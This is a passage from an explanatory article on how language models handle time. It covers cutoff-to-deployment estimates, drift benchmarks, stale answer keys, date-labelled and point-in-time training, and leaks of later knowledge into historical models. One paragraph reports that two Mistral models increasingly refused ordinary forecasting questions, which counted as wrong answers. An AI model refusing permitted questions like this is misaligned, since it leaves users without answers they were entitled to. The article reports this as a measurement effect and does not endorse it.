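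The training text of the model in the bridge example ends in December 2025. If, for illustration, D is 5 months and S is 14, the developer releases the model at the end of May 2026 and withdraws it at the end of July 2027. The expected date is 5 + 7 = 12 months after the cutoff, or the end of December 2026. Half of the 14 months fall in 2026 and half in 2027, so the two years are equally likely if the model has to name one. The only year near the cutoff that it can rule out is 2025, the last year in its text. The 2024 forecast for the bridge is therefore certainly settled, and the 2026 forecast is probably due or overdue.

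Developers' documentation shows how realistic these figures are. Anthropic lists cutoffs in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and retirement dates in *Model deprecations*, and OpenAI publishes a similar list of shutdowns. The cutoff for GPT-5 comes from *LLM knowledge cutoff dates*, which is unofficial. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* give the cutoff, release date and earliest possible retirement date for the two newest models. For older models, the table uses the date in the model's name as an approximate release date. Delays are measured from the end of the cutoff month.

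| Model | Data end | Release | Delay (months) | End of service | Months in service | Cutoff to midpoint (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | February 2024 | 6 | January 2026 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | August 2024 | 9 | January 2027 | 29 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 | December 2026 | 16 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 2 | November 2026 | 14 | 9 |
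| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 | September 2027 or later | at least 12 | at least 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 | September 2027 or later | at least 12 | at least 8 |

Adding about a year to the cutoff is a sensible rule for recent models, but older ones needed one and a half to two years. The delay between cutoff and release can also differ a lot between neighboring models. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 with the same cutoff as GPT-5, which was by then more than 13 months old. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9. That delay of about four months is twice as long as its successor's.

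A model has to estimate its training cutoff, the typical delay before release and the typical time in service from its training text, and each estimate is uncertain. Pęzik and colleagues note that models may state a cutoff that is too early and also invent events from well after it. Figures for the delay and time in service also go out of date. Text that ends in 2025 mostly describes models from 2023 and 2024, so a model that learned from it would expect longer delays than developers now have.

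Use isn't spread evenly over time, either. Many people switch to a newer model as soon as one appears, which puts the average question earlier than the midpoint. Open models make the average later, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them for years after the developer loses interest. A clue in the prompt can be more informative than the whole calculation. If the user attaches a news report from March 2027, the present can't be earlier than that.

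Some models reason roughly this way but don't follow the reasoning to its conclusion. The software company Opper polls several models on the same question and publishes their explanations. In Opper's *What year is it today*, one model wrote that developers typically keep models in use for a year or more after the cutoff and that its own knowledge reached into 2025, then answered 2025. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* (March 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited "typical deployment timelines" and also chose 2025. Anthropic had released that model in early 2026, so 2025 was never the right answer for its users.

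## How accuracy changes as the world moves past the training data

Temporal drift is the change in a model's accuracy as the dates of the questions move away from the period its training text covers. Researchers measure it by testing one finished model on text or questions from successive months before and after its cutoff and plotting the monthly scores.

The score usually falls, for three different reasons. The model whose training text ends in December 2025 shows all three when it is asked about the city with the bridge in 2026. It can't know that the theater burned down in March, because that is a new event. It gives last year's bus fare because the fare has changed since its training data was written. And it predicts the wording of the local news less well because reporters now write about tolls and use a nickname for the bridge that didn't exist in 2025. Only the bus fare is strictly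 an outdated answer, but all three problems lower the score. The score can also fall because some months produce harder questions, which has nothing to do with the model.

### The founding study

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained a model with 287 million weights on text up to September 2017, then tested it on documents from 2018 and 2019, with 1,000 from each month. They did this for each of three collections, two of news and one of scientific abstracts.

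Perplexity alone would have been misleading, since it also rises in months with longer documents. The researchers therefore trained a second model of the same size on the same amount of text, but let that text run through 2019 (leaving out the test documents). For each month m they compared the two:

drift(m) = perplexity of the older model on m / perplexity of the up-to-date model on m − 1

| Collection | Up-to-date model | Older model | Drift over both years | Share of the up-to-date model's text from 2018–2019 |
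|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The gap widened in all three collections as the test months moved further from 2017. It was largest where the comparison model had seen the most recent text, so its size partly reflects that model.

In the WMT news, the older model's predictions worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", had a perplexity of 110, compared with 22 for all words. A new word's perplexity was 695 at its first appearance in a document but only 76 at its second if the first was still in the model's context, since a model can copy a name it has just read even if it never learned it in training.

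A model with 448 million weights had lower perplexity throughout but got worse at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller up-to-date model was outperforming it.

Two further tests help separate missing facts from outdated language. On 438 questions about who held a government office in 2019, models whose training text ended earlier were less accurate. But when the researchers supplied the news article containing the answer, models trained to the end of 2008 and to the end of 2009 had identical scores on questions from 2009, so one year of outdated language had no measurable effect by itself.

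Later researchers have mostly replaced perplexity with questions, partly because a model that finds new text less predictable doesn't necessarily answer worse.

### Questions from the daily news

The largest such test is Daily Oracle, which Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?* Every day, a language model turns that day's articles from outlets such as CNN and NPR into questions phrased as if the outcome were still open. One question is which streaming service a film will be available on by May 2024. The published results cover 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

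Over those five years, average accuracy across the models fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for four of the eight models.

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
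| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell ten points in the year of its cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had fallen eight by 2023, before its own cutoff, as one would expect if training data contains less text from the period just before the cutoff. But multiple-choice accuracy started to fall faster around September 2021 for every model, whatever its cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest that many training collections contain more text from before that date. A change in the questions could also explain the faster decline, as it could the break that many models shared in February 2023 in the news test by Pęzik and colleagues.

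Refusals also exaggerate the decline. Two models from Mistral increasingly refused to predict the future, and because each refusal counted as a wrong answer, their accuracy on true-or-false questions fell well below 50%. Without those two models, the average drop in yearly true-or-false accuracy between 2020 and 2024 is 9.5 points instead of 11.9.

When the models got the article that a question came from, accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined over time. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' grasp of the language was out of date. That conflicts with the reading test in *Mind the Gap*, although a slow effect has more time to appear over five years than over one. The questions may also have become less clear, which is hard to rule out without an up-to-date comparison model like the one Lazaridou and colleagues trained.

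### Current models, and a check for harder questions

The FinCutBench test of financial news includes such a check. Li and colleagues tested ten main models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and accuracy clearly declined for all but the smallest. Four older Qwen2.5 models answered the same questions and mostly scored near 25%, the level of guessing. Accuracy fell more for the five main models in this comparison than for the older ones, so harder questions can't explain the whole decline.

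The check matters even more in a second experiment, in which models had to recall the quarterly earnings per share of 50 US companies. An answer counted as correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. The table compares accuracy on earnings published before each model's knowledge began to decline with accuracy on earnings published after it had bottomed out. The next-to-last column gives the change in accuracy for an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, on the same questions.

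| Model | Before | After | Change (points) | Older model's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 31.3% | −56.0 | −9.3 | −46.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.7% | 25.3% | −26.3 | −10.0 | −16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.3% | 29.7% | −10.7 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.7% | 13.7% | −7.0 | −4.0 | −3.0 |

Sol clearly knew most of the earlier results and few of the later ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 dropped almost eleven points, probably because the later figures were harder to guess rather than because of drift, since the older model fell by nearly as much.

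Li and colleagues also gave the models past financial data and asked them to forecast the same earnings. The average error roughly doubled between the two periods for all four models. It rose about as much for the older model, and simple projections from past earnings also got worse. Without these comparisons, the four models' errors would have looked like a dramatic loss of ability at the cutoff.

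Other recent tests need the same caution. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), nine models scored 6 to 24 points lower on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. But three of the models had training data that extended past the newest puzzles' dates, and two of those three had some of the largest drops (16 and 24 points). With only 56 recent puzzles, chance accounts for some of the variation. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that forecasting accuracy fell each month from May to August 2025, which it attributes to events further in the future being harder to predict.

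Drift also depends on the subject. In *VeriTaS* (2026), models judged claims from published fact-checks without searching the web. Their average squared error rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.8 after their cutoffs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. By contrast, *Test of Time* (2025) found no consistent drop at the cutoff on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months. A model can solve a new physics problem using what it learned in training, but it needs newer information to know who won an election held after its cutoff.

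All these curves describe knowledge stored in the weights. Users of a commercial chatbot may see much less drift. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered 88.1% of questions about emerging news correctly over 14 days, and the best reached about 95%.

### What kind of wrong answer

A falling accuracy curve shows that a model is wrong more often, but not what it answered instead. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) sorts six small models' wrong answers about heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners by comparing each answer with a dated list of everyone who had held the position.

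When a fact had changed since the model's cutoff, the model could give three kinds of answer. It could name whoever held the position at the cutoff, which is the best it could have learned. It could name someone who had already left by then, which means it failed to use newer text. Or it could give a name that matched nobody on the list.

Unmatched names were the most common outcome in every model, making up 52% to 86% of these wrong answers. The models named the holder at the cutoff in 7% to 21% of them and an earlier holder in 7% to 27%. Some unmatched names may be correct answers missing from the list, but most of the errors in this test don't seem to be outdated answers.

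Elbadry and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal numbers to identify facts that had changed since the cutoff. It scored 0.80 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, while methods based on the model's confidence or on signs of truthfulness scored 0.49 to 0.56. The model can't have learned about changes after its data ended, so the classifier presumably detects how likely a fact of that kind is to change. A model can therefore give an outdated answer with full confidence even though its internal numbers contain evidence that the answer needs checking.

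The format of a test can hide outdated answers, too. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, evolveQA, built from time-stamped reports by cloud companies and the World Health Organization. Models often gave an outdated answer when answering in their own words but picked the current one from a list.

### Do models heed a year in the question?

If a question states a year, the model should answer for that year. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) used eight tests to check whether six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4, do this. In their simplest example of failure, a model correctly names Nawaz Sharif as Pakistan's prime minister in 1992 but gives the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

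Three of the tests reword a question that the model has already answered correctly.

| Change | Example | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Relative date instead of a year | "17 years ago" instead of "in 2006" | 28% to 50% |
| No date | "played for which team?" | 40% to 48% |
| Ask for the date instead | "When did he play for Fiorentina?" | 47% to 68% |

Removing the date from the questions left 52% to 60% of the correct answers unchanged. This is worrying because, for those questions, the original correct answer is no evidence that the model used the year. Losing the other correct answers is less worrying and not necessarily a fault, because a question without a date may have several right answers.

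The relative dates are a fairer test. Wallat and colleagues asked a model what year it was and counted back from its answer, and the models could do the subtraction when asked separately. The models still lost at least a quarter of their correct answers when the questions used relative dates. One model, asked which team the footballer Bernardo Corradi played for in 2006, answered Fiorentina. When "17 years ago" replaced "in 2006", it answered Inter Milan, and when asked when he had played for Fiorentina, it replied that he never had.

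Moving the year to the front of the question raised accuracy in every model, by 0.6% to 4.8%. This fits Niwa and colleagues' finding that a year can change how a model represents a name only if the year comes before the name.

Another test put the wrong year in the question. The models gave the original answers much less often, but all six scored almost the same whether the year was off by one or by ten, which is odd enough to suggest a mistake in the data.

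In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 721 questions about medical recommendations that changed between an old and a new version of a clinical guideline. Accuracy on the newest version declined gradually the more recently it was published, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. When the researchers changed the year in the question to that of the older guideline, the models were 25% to 54% as accurate as before.

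Models favor the former mayor, but here they fail to give the older answer even when the question includes its year. Either they never learned the old recommendation well, or they treat "which option is correct?" as a question about current medicine.

Guan and colleagues then tested whether a model agreed with each version's recommendation as of every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no clear pattern. The test is strict, because a few stray answers among the 54 for each guideline pair can disrupt the pattern. Judging by the percentages, the sample was also small, at only about 55 pairs.

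Models also often get the month of an event wrong. Herel, Bartek and Mikolov (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, put each of 1,150 events into a sentence with each of the 24 months of 2022 and 2023, and checked which month made the sentence most probable. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the right month for 39.7% of events. Instruction-tuned versions did worse than their base models.

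Stating the year in a question can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) compared three kinds of question: those with no date, those with the word "recently" and those with a stated year. Scores for 2023 and 2024 dipped for all three kinds.

### When the answer key is out of date

All of these tests rely on answer keys, which can also go out of date. An answer key written in 2019 is a list of undated claims. SelfAware, a set of test questions from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

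In July 2025, Jiang, Chang and colleagues looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five widely used benchmarks (*When Benchmarks Age*, 2025). The last column is the product of their two figures, which gives the share of the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Of those, outdated | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
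| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The answer keys are badly out of date on time-sensitive questions, but this affects only a small part of most overall scores. On those questions, current answers were marked wrong in 7.6% to 24.1% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. An old key can therefore make a better-informed model look worse. GPT-4o mini, which agreed most often with the current facts, had current answers marked wrong most often on four of the five benchmarks.

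These percentages are probably somewhat high. In a manual check, about 10% of the looked-up answers were wrong, and each error could make a correct answer in the key look outdated. The BoolQ figure is especially doubtful. BoolQ questions have only two possible answers, and GPT-4o mini agreed with the looked-up answer 78% of the time. If 64% of the key were outdated, at least 42% of the model's answers would be marked wrong despite being current, but Jiang and colleagues report 17%.

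BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and the passages are as old as the answer key. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the current facts slightly more often than they matched the key (by 2.7 points), but with the passage they matched the key more often, by 12.2 points.

### What drift curves can say about stale forecasts

A drift curve gives a rough date after which a model's beliefs about outcomes are guesses. It also shows how accurate those guesses are on average, which is what matters for the bridge's 2026 opening.

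The curve shows little about the failed 2024 opening, which falls in a period when accuracy is still high. A model could answer 75% of the questions from 2024 correctly and still be wrong about nearly every postponed project, because few of the questions are about such projects.

Daily Oracle comes closest to testing this, since its questions read like forecasts and many have outcomes from before a model's cutoff. But as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, questions drawn from the news miss things that never happened. For example, a bridge that failed to open and got little coverage would rarely produce a question. Even the questions whose answer is "no" tend to be built around a real event, such as one that asks whether the key witness at a 2024 trial will be someone other than Michael Cohen.

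To detect the influence of old forecasts, researchers could record the first date announced for each event and include it among the wrong options. For the bridge, the options might be 2026, 2024 and two years that nobody announced. If models that answer wrongly choose 2024 much more often than the other wrong years, old forecasts are influencing their answers. For answers in a model's own words, the sorting method of Elbadry and colleagues would need a new category for answers that match an earlier prediction.

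## Training models on text marked with its date

The 900 documents that name the former mayor outweigh the 100 that name her successor because nothing shows the model which documents are newer. A developer who knows when each text was written can put a label such as "year: 2018" in front of it before training. The model then learns which words to expect in a text from a given year.

Ordinary pretraining fits P(y | x), the probability of the missing or next words y given the text x around or before them. Date conditioning fits P(y | x, t) instead, where t is the date on the label. An undated model can learn only the mixture formula's sum over all years, while a dated one can learn each year's answer separately. For the mayor's name, the lowest possible average loss is 0.33 without a date and 0 with one, since each year has a single mayor. Whenever the answer depends on the year, a model can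 lower its pretraining loss by using the label.

### The original experiment

The approach goes back to the paper by Dhingra and colleagues on facts that go out of date. They started from T5, an open Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2020, taking the dates from web addresses or page code.
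2. They split the articles into sentences and blanked out names and dates, as in "the ___ election could hit euro", where the answer in 2017 was "French".
3. They trained on the articles from 2010 to 2018 for 300,000 steps and kept 2019 and 2020 for testing.
4. They built a second test from Wikidata, with 50,310 statements such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", each paired with a year.

The table compares three ways of training on the same articles: a single model given no dates, nine separate models, one for each year, and a single model with the year in front of every sentence. The F1 scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

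| Training | Weights | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Facts, 2010–18 | Facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 0.7 billion | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 6.6 billion | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year in front of the text | 0.7 billion | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The label improved every score, but only by 1.5 to 2.4 points. The difference is clearer in individual answers. When asked who led the British government in 2011, the undated model answered Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the dated model answered David Cameron. For the chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the undated model gave Janet Yellen and the dated model gave her successor, Jerome Powell. The undated model tended to choose the most prominent name from the whole period, so its answer could be too recent or out of date.

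However, the undated model apparently was not told the year in the test questions, so part of its deficit may come from not knowing which year a question was about. The experiment therefore shows that a date helps when the developer supplies it in both training and testing, but not how much of the gain would remain if the undated model were also given the year in the question.

The benefit also depended on the model's size. The date label made no real difference on the Wikidata facts for a model with 110 million weights (20.5 with it, 20.7 without), but it added 2.1 points for one with 11 billion. The advantage shrank slightly when the researchers extended the training period back to 2004. They suggest that a model needs more capacity to remember separate facts for more years, which matters for web text that spans decades.

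### Later years and cheaper updates

None of the three approaches predicted any of the facts that changed after 2018. The dated model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it was more likely to carry over facts that had stayed the same.

A model should become less certain as the date a question asks about moves further past its training data, and its confidence should fall faster for facts that change often, such as who coaches a football team, than for facts that rarely change, such as a country's capital. Dhingra and colleagues took statements that each model had completed correctly for 2018 and gradually raised the year to 2029. All the models grew less confident in the 2018 answer. In the model trained on dated text, confidence fell markedly faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for those that had not.

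They also wrote 86 statements about future locations, in three groups: landmarks, which never move; athletes, who change cities every few years; and annual events such as the NBA All-Star Game. They measured the models' uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The dated model's entropy rose most for the annual events and stayed nearly flat for the other two groups until 2022. After that it rose even for landmarks. The undated model also ranked the three groups correctly, so some of the ability to tell which facts change comes from training on text from many years rather than from the date labels.

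The largest practical gain was in updating the model. To add the news of 2019, a developer could retrain the model on all the articles for 300,000 steps. The existing dated model matched the retrained one after 10,000 further steps on an even mix of new and old articles. With date labels, a fact from 2019 doesn't have to displace the one from 2015. The dated model kept nearly all its accuracy on earlier years, whereas the undated model improved on 2019 but got worse on 2010 to 2018.

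### What a label does for the bridge

Suppose the training text includes "year: 2021. The bridge will open in 2024" and "year: 2023. The bridge will open in 2026". Without the year labels, the two statements conflict, and the model tends to give whichever date appears more often. The labels make each statement a correct record of the plan at the time, so a model given the label "year: 2025" should answer 2026, however many articles from 2021 say 2024. A label also shows which year "The bridge opens next year" refers to when the article has lost the masthead that dated it.

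Date labels therefore directly address the problem of a model presenting an abandoned plan as current. They do less to stop it from turning a forecast into a fact, because the label "2021" shows when someone made the prediction but not whether it came true. The model still needs a later report to learn the outcome.

Only 3.9% of the sentences in Dhingra and colleagues' news collection mention a year between 2010 and 2018, so the labels add a lot of information that the text lacks. The labels are approximate, because a sentence can be about a different time from when it was written. For example, a 2025 article about the pandemic would put the former mayor's name under the label "2025". The experiment did not score failed forecasts separately, so the effect of labels on them is an inference.

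### Separate models for separate periods

Instead of labeling the text, a developer can divide it by date and train a model on each part. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, did this with 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024. They trained six models of 480 million weights, called experts, each on a different two-year slice. For a question about a given year, the system excludes the experts trained on later slices and combines the predictions of the rest:

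P(next word) = Σ w(k) × P(next word | expert k)

The weights w(k) add up to 1. They can be equal, or a small additional network can learn to set them from the text of the question.

This keeps out later knowledge, but it doesn't make the model favor the newest knowledge. If five such experts covered the mayor example from 2016 to 2025, the first four would give all their probability to the former mayor, and the last would split its probability evenly between the former mayor and the new one. With equal weights, the former mayor would get (4 + 0.5) / 5 = 90%, the same as in an undated model. Any improvement on present-day questions has to come from the learned weights.

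On 10,063 questions whose answers change over time, the best versions of the system scored about 3% higher than open models with around 3 billion weights, which were given the year in the prompt. Faro and colleagues stress how small each expert is by comparison, but six of them together have 2.9 billion weights. They also report up to 15% fewer errors involving later knowledge. On general tests, the system scored 5.6% lower on average than a single model trained on all the text, which is a fairly clean estimate of how much splitting the training among experts lowers performance.

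Other researchers train point-in-time models, each limited to text from before a fixed date. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) introduced an early series, and *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) started with text up to December 1999 and added later text in stages. Two series from 2026 used far more text. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on text in date order and saved a copy after each year of text.

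| Series | Models | Training text | Average score | Score of an undated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiMoE | 6 experts, 0.48 billion weights each | 100 billion tokens in all | 49.6 | 52.5 (one model, same text) |
| DatedGPT, 2024 version | 12 models, 1.3 billion each | about 100 billion tokens each | 41.8 | 41.1 (SmolLM, 1.7 billion) |
| Kelly and colleagues, 2024 version | 12 saved copies, 4 billion each | 1 trillion tokens | 58.1 | 69.2 (Gemma 3, 4 billion) |

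The averages in different rows cover different tests, so only the two scores in the same row are comparable. DatedGPT's small lead over SmolLM comes entirely from an instruction-following test. It scored lower on the other six tests.

Kelly and colleagues argue that a model loses "very little" ability by avoiding later knowledge, but their best model trails a Gemma model of the same size by 11 points. The gap is only about one point on everyday physical reasoning but 27 on easy science questions. Model size can't explain the gap, but the amount or quality of the training text might, so the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to the cutoff.

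Training a separate model from scratch for each cutoff also takes a lot of compute. Yan and colleagues say one round of pretraining takes about 2,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. If a round means one model, the twelve models took about 24,000 hours. Saving copies of a model during one chronological run takes much less compute, because a single pass through the text covers all twelve cutoffs.

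Researchers build these model families mainly to test predictions about the past without hindsight. Yan and colleagues had their models judge 61,290 news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. The 2024 model's judgments predicted the next day's returns better than those of models whose data ended before each headline's year, presumably in part because its training data included later events.

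A point-in-time model from 2021 would correctly treat the bridge's 2024 opening as a prediction not yet settled. But the newest model in the family is no better protected against stale claims than any other model, because its training text can still contain all the older ones. A researcher could compare the models from 2021, 2023 and 2025 to see when the answer about the bridge changes, but the models do little to help a user who wants the current answer.

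### How later knowledge gets past a cutoff

Errors in the dating of training text are unusually easy to spot in historical models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard Library's collections. Yet the model could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

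The researchers traced both answers to serials, such as journals. The library's main date for a single book is the year it was printed, but for a serial it may be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass the filter if the first volume came out before 1913. The same mistake would spoil a training set marked with dates. If a city newsletter began in 2016 and a catalog gives that year to every issue, the model will learn from the 2025 issue announcing the new mayor that she held office in 2016.

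Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found similar leaks in a model meant to be trained only on text from 1930 or earlier. One version described Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter model has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. They point to wrong catalog dates and to modern introductions and footnotes in old books as sources of leaks. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages also sometimes inserts present-day facts into the text.

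Later knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining, through the examples used to turn it into an assistant. Levine and colleagues drew their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's answers. After that stage, a smaller version of the model wrote in listicles.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an example answer only if each of its words appeared in a source passage from before 1913 or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Yan and colleagues applied a similar rule to about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each of their twelve years. The rule keeps out new names and terms, but a modern model can still influence which questions and passages are included.

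Luo and colleagues measured the remaining leakage by asking TypewriterLM about 1,168 events after 1913. The more extensively tuned version gave correct information about 0.6% of them, or roughly seven, and also got the year right for about one. But it gave correct information about only 20.3% of the events before 1913, and both correct information and the right year for only 6.2%, so the low leakage partly reflects poor recall in general.

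The model is also much less capable than modern ones. It answered 43.3% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B. Some of the difference arises because the tests are written in modern English. When the researchers rewrote common-sense questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Matching facts is not enough to show that a model represents its period faithfully, so *Chronologic* (2026) also estimates a date from the style of a model's answer and compares it with estimates for real passages published within ten years of the target date.

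### Training order as a hidden date

Developers can also use dates to order the training documents from oldest to newest, without writing the dates into the text. The most recent training usually has the strongest effect on a model. If the 100 documents naming the new mayor come last, her name may become the default answer even though the other 900 outnumber them.

*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with 6 billion weights, each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text. One was trained on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, and the other on crawls from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled order. The shuffled model did better on general tests for the first half of training, but the two performed equally well by the end. On 7,167 questions about changing facts, the chronological model had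 more current knowledge, while the shuffled model did best on older years.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. The finished chronological model had an extra year of crawls, which would help it with questions about 2024, but it had only about 315 billion tokens per year of crawls, compared with an average of 500 billion for the shuffled model. The result is good evidence that order matters, but a test on identical text would be stronger.

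In October 2026, Zhao and Zhu ran that kind of controlled test in *Specialists Learn Faster*, though with invented data and much smaller models. They generated biographies of 25,000 people, each with 1,000 records between 2000 and 2024. Each person's birthplace stayed fixed, while their employer changed about ten times. They trained models on the same records in chronological or shuffled order, with or without the year in front.

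They then taught each model a new fact, such as a new employer, by training a small add-on to its weights until the new answer became more probable than the old one. In four pairs of 110-million-weight models trained without years, the chronological models needed 44% to 52% fewer steps to learn the kinds of facts that change. In the first pair, replacing an old fact took the chronological model 44 steps and the other model 89. When the test also included fixed facts such as birthplaces, the reduction was 37% to 42% for models trained without years and 27% to 29% for models trained with them. The reduction was larger in models with 350 million and 682 million weights.

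Zhao and Zhu explain the difference with an approximate rule:

steps ≈ initial gap / (learning rate × initial gradient × constant)

The gap is how far the new answer starts behind the old one, and the gradient measures how strongly the first training step changes the weights. Chronological models often started with just as large a gap, but they closed it faster because their gradients were about 2.5 times as large on average.

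The faster updates came at a price. The chronological models forgot earlier years, even when every record carried its year. To see why, consider how much the year helps to predict a value V once the person and the attribute, together called I, are known:

benefit of the year Y = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

H is the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. In the mayor example, the benefit of the year label is 0.47 bits over all 1,000 documents. But when a model trains on documents in date order, one record of a person almost always agrees with the next, so the label hardly matters at any given moment. Zhao and Zhu put its benefit within a stretch of date-ordered training at no more than 0.01 bits, compared with 0.69 bits in shuffled text, where the model has to use the label.

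That creates a choice between current answers by default and reliable answers about the past. Zhao and Zhu compromised by shuffling the records from before 2021 and putting the later ones in date order. The resulting model answered both kinds of question well and needed 16% to 44% fewer steps to update than a model trained on fully shuffled records. Training on real crawls in order may provide some of the same protection by accident, because each new crawl contains many old pages and the model keeps training on older facts.

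A model can also retain traces of the order in which it learned things. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B in six stages on facts about 16,000 famous people, replacing their names with made-up aliases. Probes on the model's activations could distinguish aliases from the first and last stages with about 90% accuracy, even for aliases the probes had not been trained on. Repeating an early stage at the end moved its aliases to the "most recent" position. With further training, the model itself could report the stage of aliases left out of that training about 80% of the time.

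This signal was surprisingly durable. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, the probes were still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. But when Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the six sets from the start, the probes did no better than chance. The signal reflects when the model learned something, not when someone wrote it. In a shuffled collection, the bridge's postponement may come before its announcement, so even a model that could use this signal could not tell from it which plan was newer.

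### Why large assistants may not use dated training

Fabre and colleagues describe training on shuffled text from all years as standard practice for open models. Companies that sell the largest assistants disclose much less about their training text, so some may mark it with dates without saying so. There is no good public evidence that marking text with dates is standard, and several obstacles would explain why it might not be.

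Many documents have no date. *Time Machine GPT* attributes the usual mixing of text from different periods to a lack of dated collections. A developer could discard undated pages, but that would remove a large amount of useful text. Labeling them "year: unknown" would keep the text, but answers from different periods would still compete whenever a user asks a question without a date.

Wrong dates may be worse than missing ones. DatedGPT, TiMoE and the models by Kelly and colleagues all use versions of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Kelly and colleagues call its timestamps publication dates, while the other two papers call them crawl dates. Crawl dates are good enough for a strict cutoff, since a crawler can't copy a page before it exists. But labeling the old bridge article with its crawl date would produce "year: 2025. The bridge will open in 2024". A model trained without date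 labels could at least learn from other text that this plan was old, but the label marks it as current in 2025.

A single date also can't describe a page with text from several years, such as the 2021 bridge article with its 2023 addition. Developers could date each paragraph separately where a site publishes its edit history, as Wikipedia does, but most sites don't.

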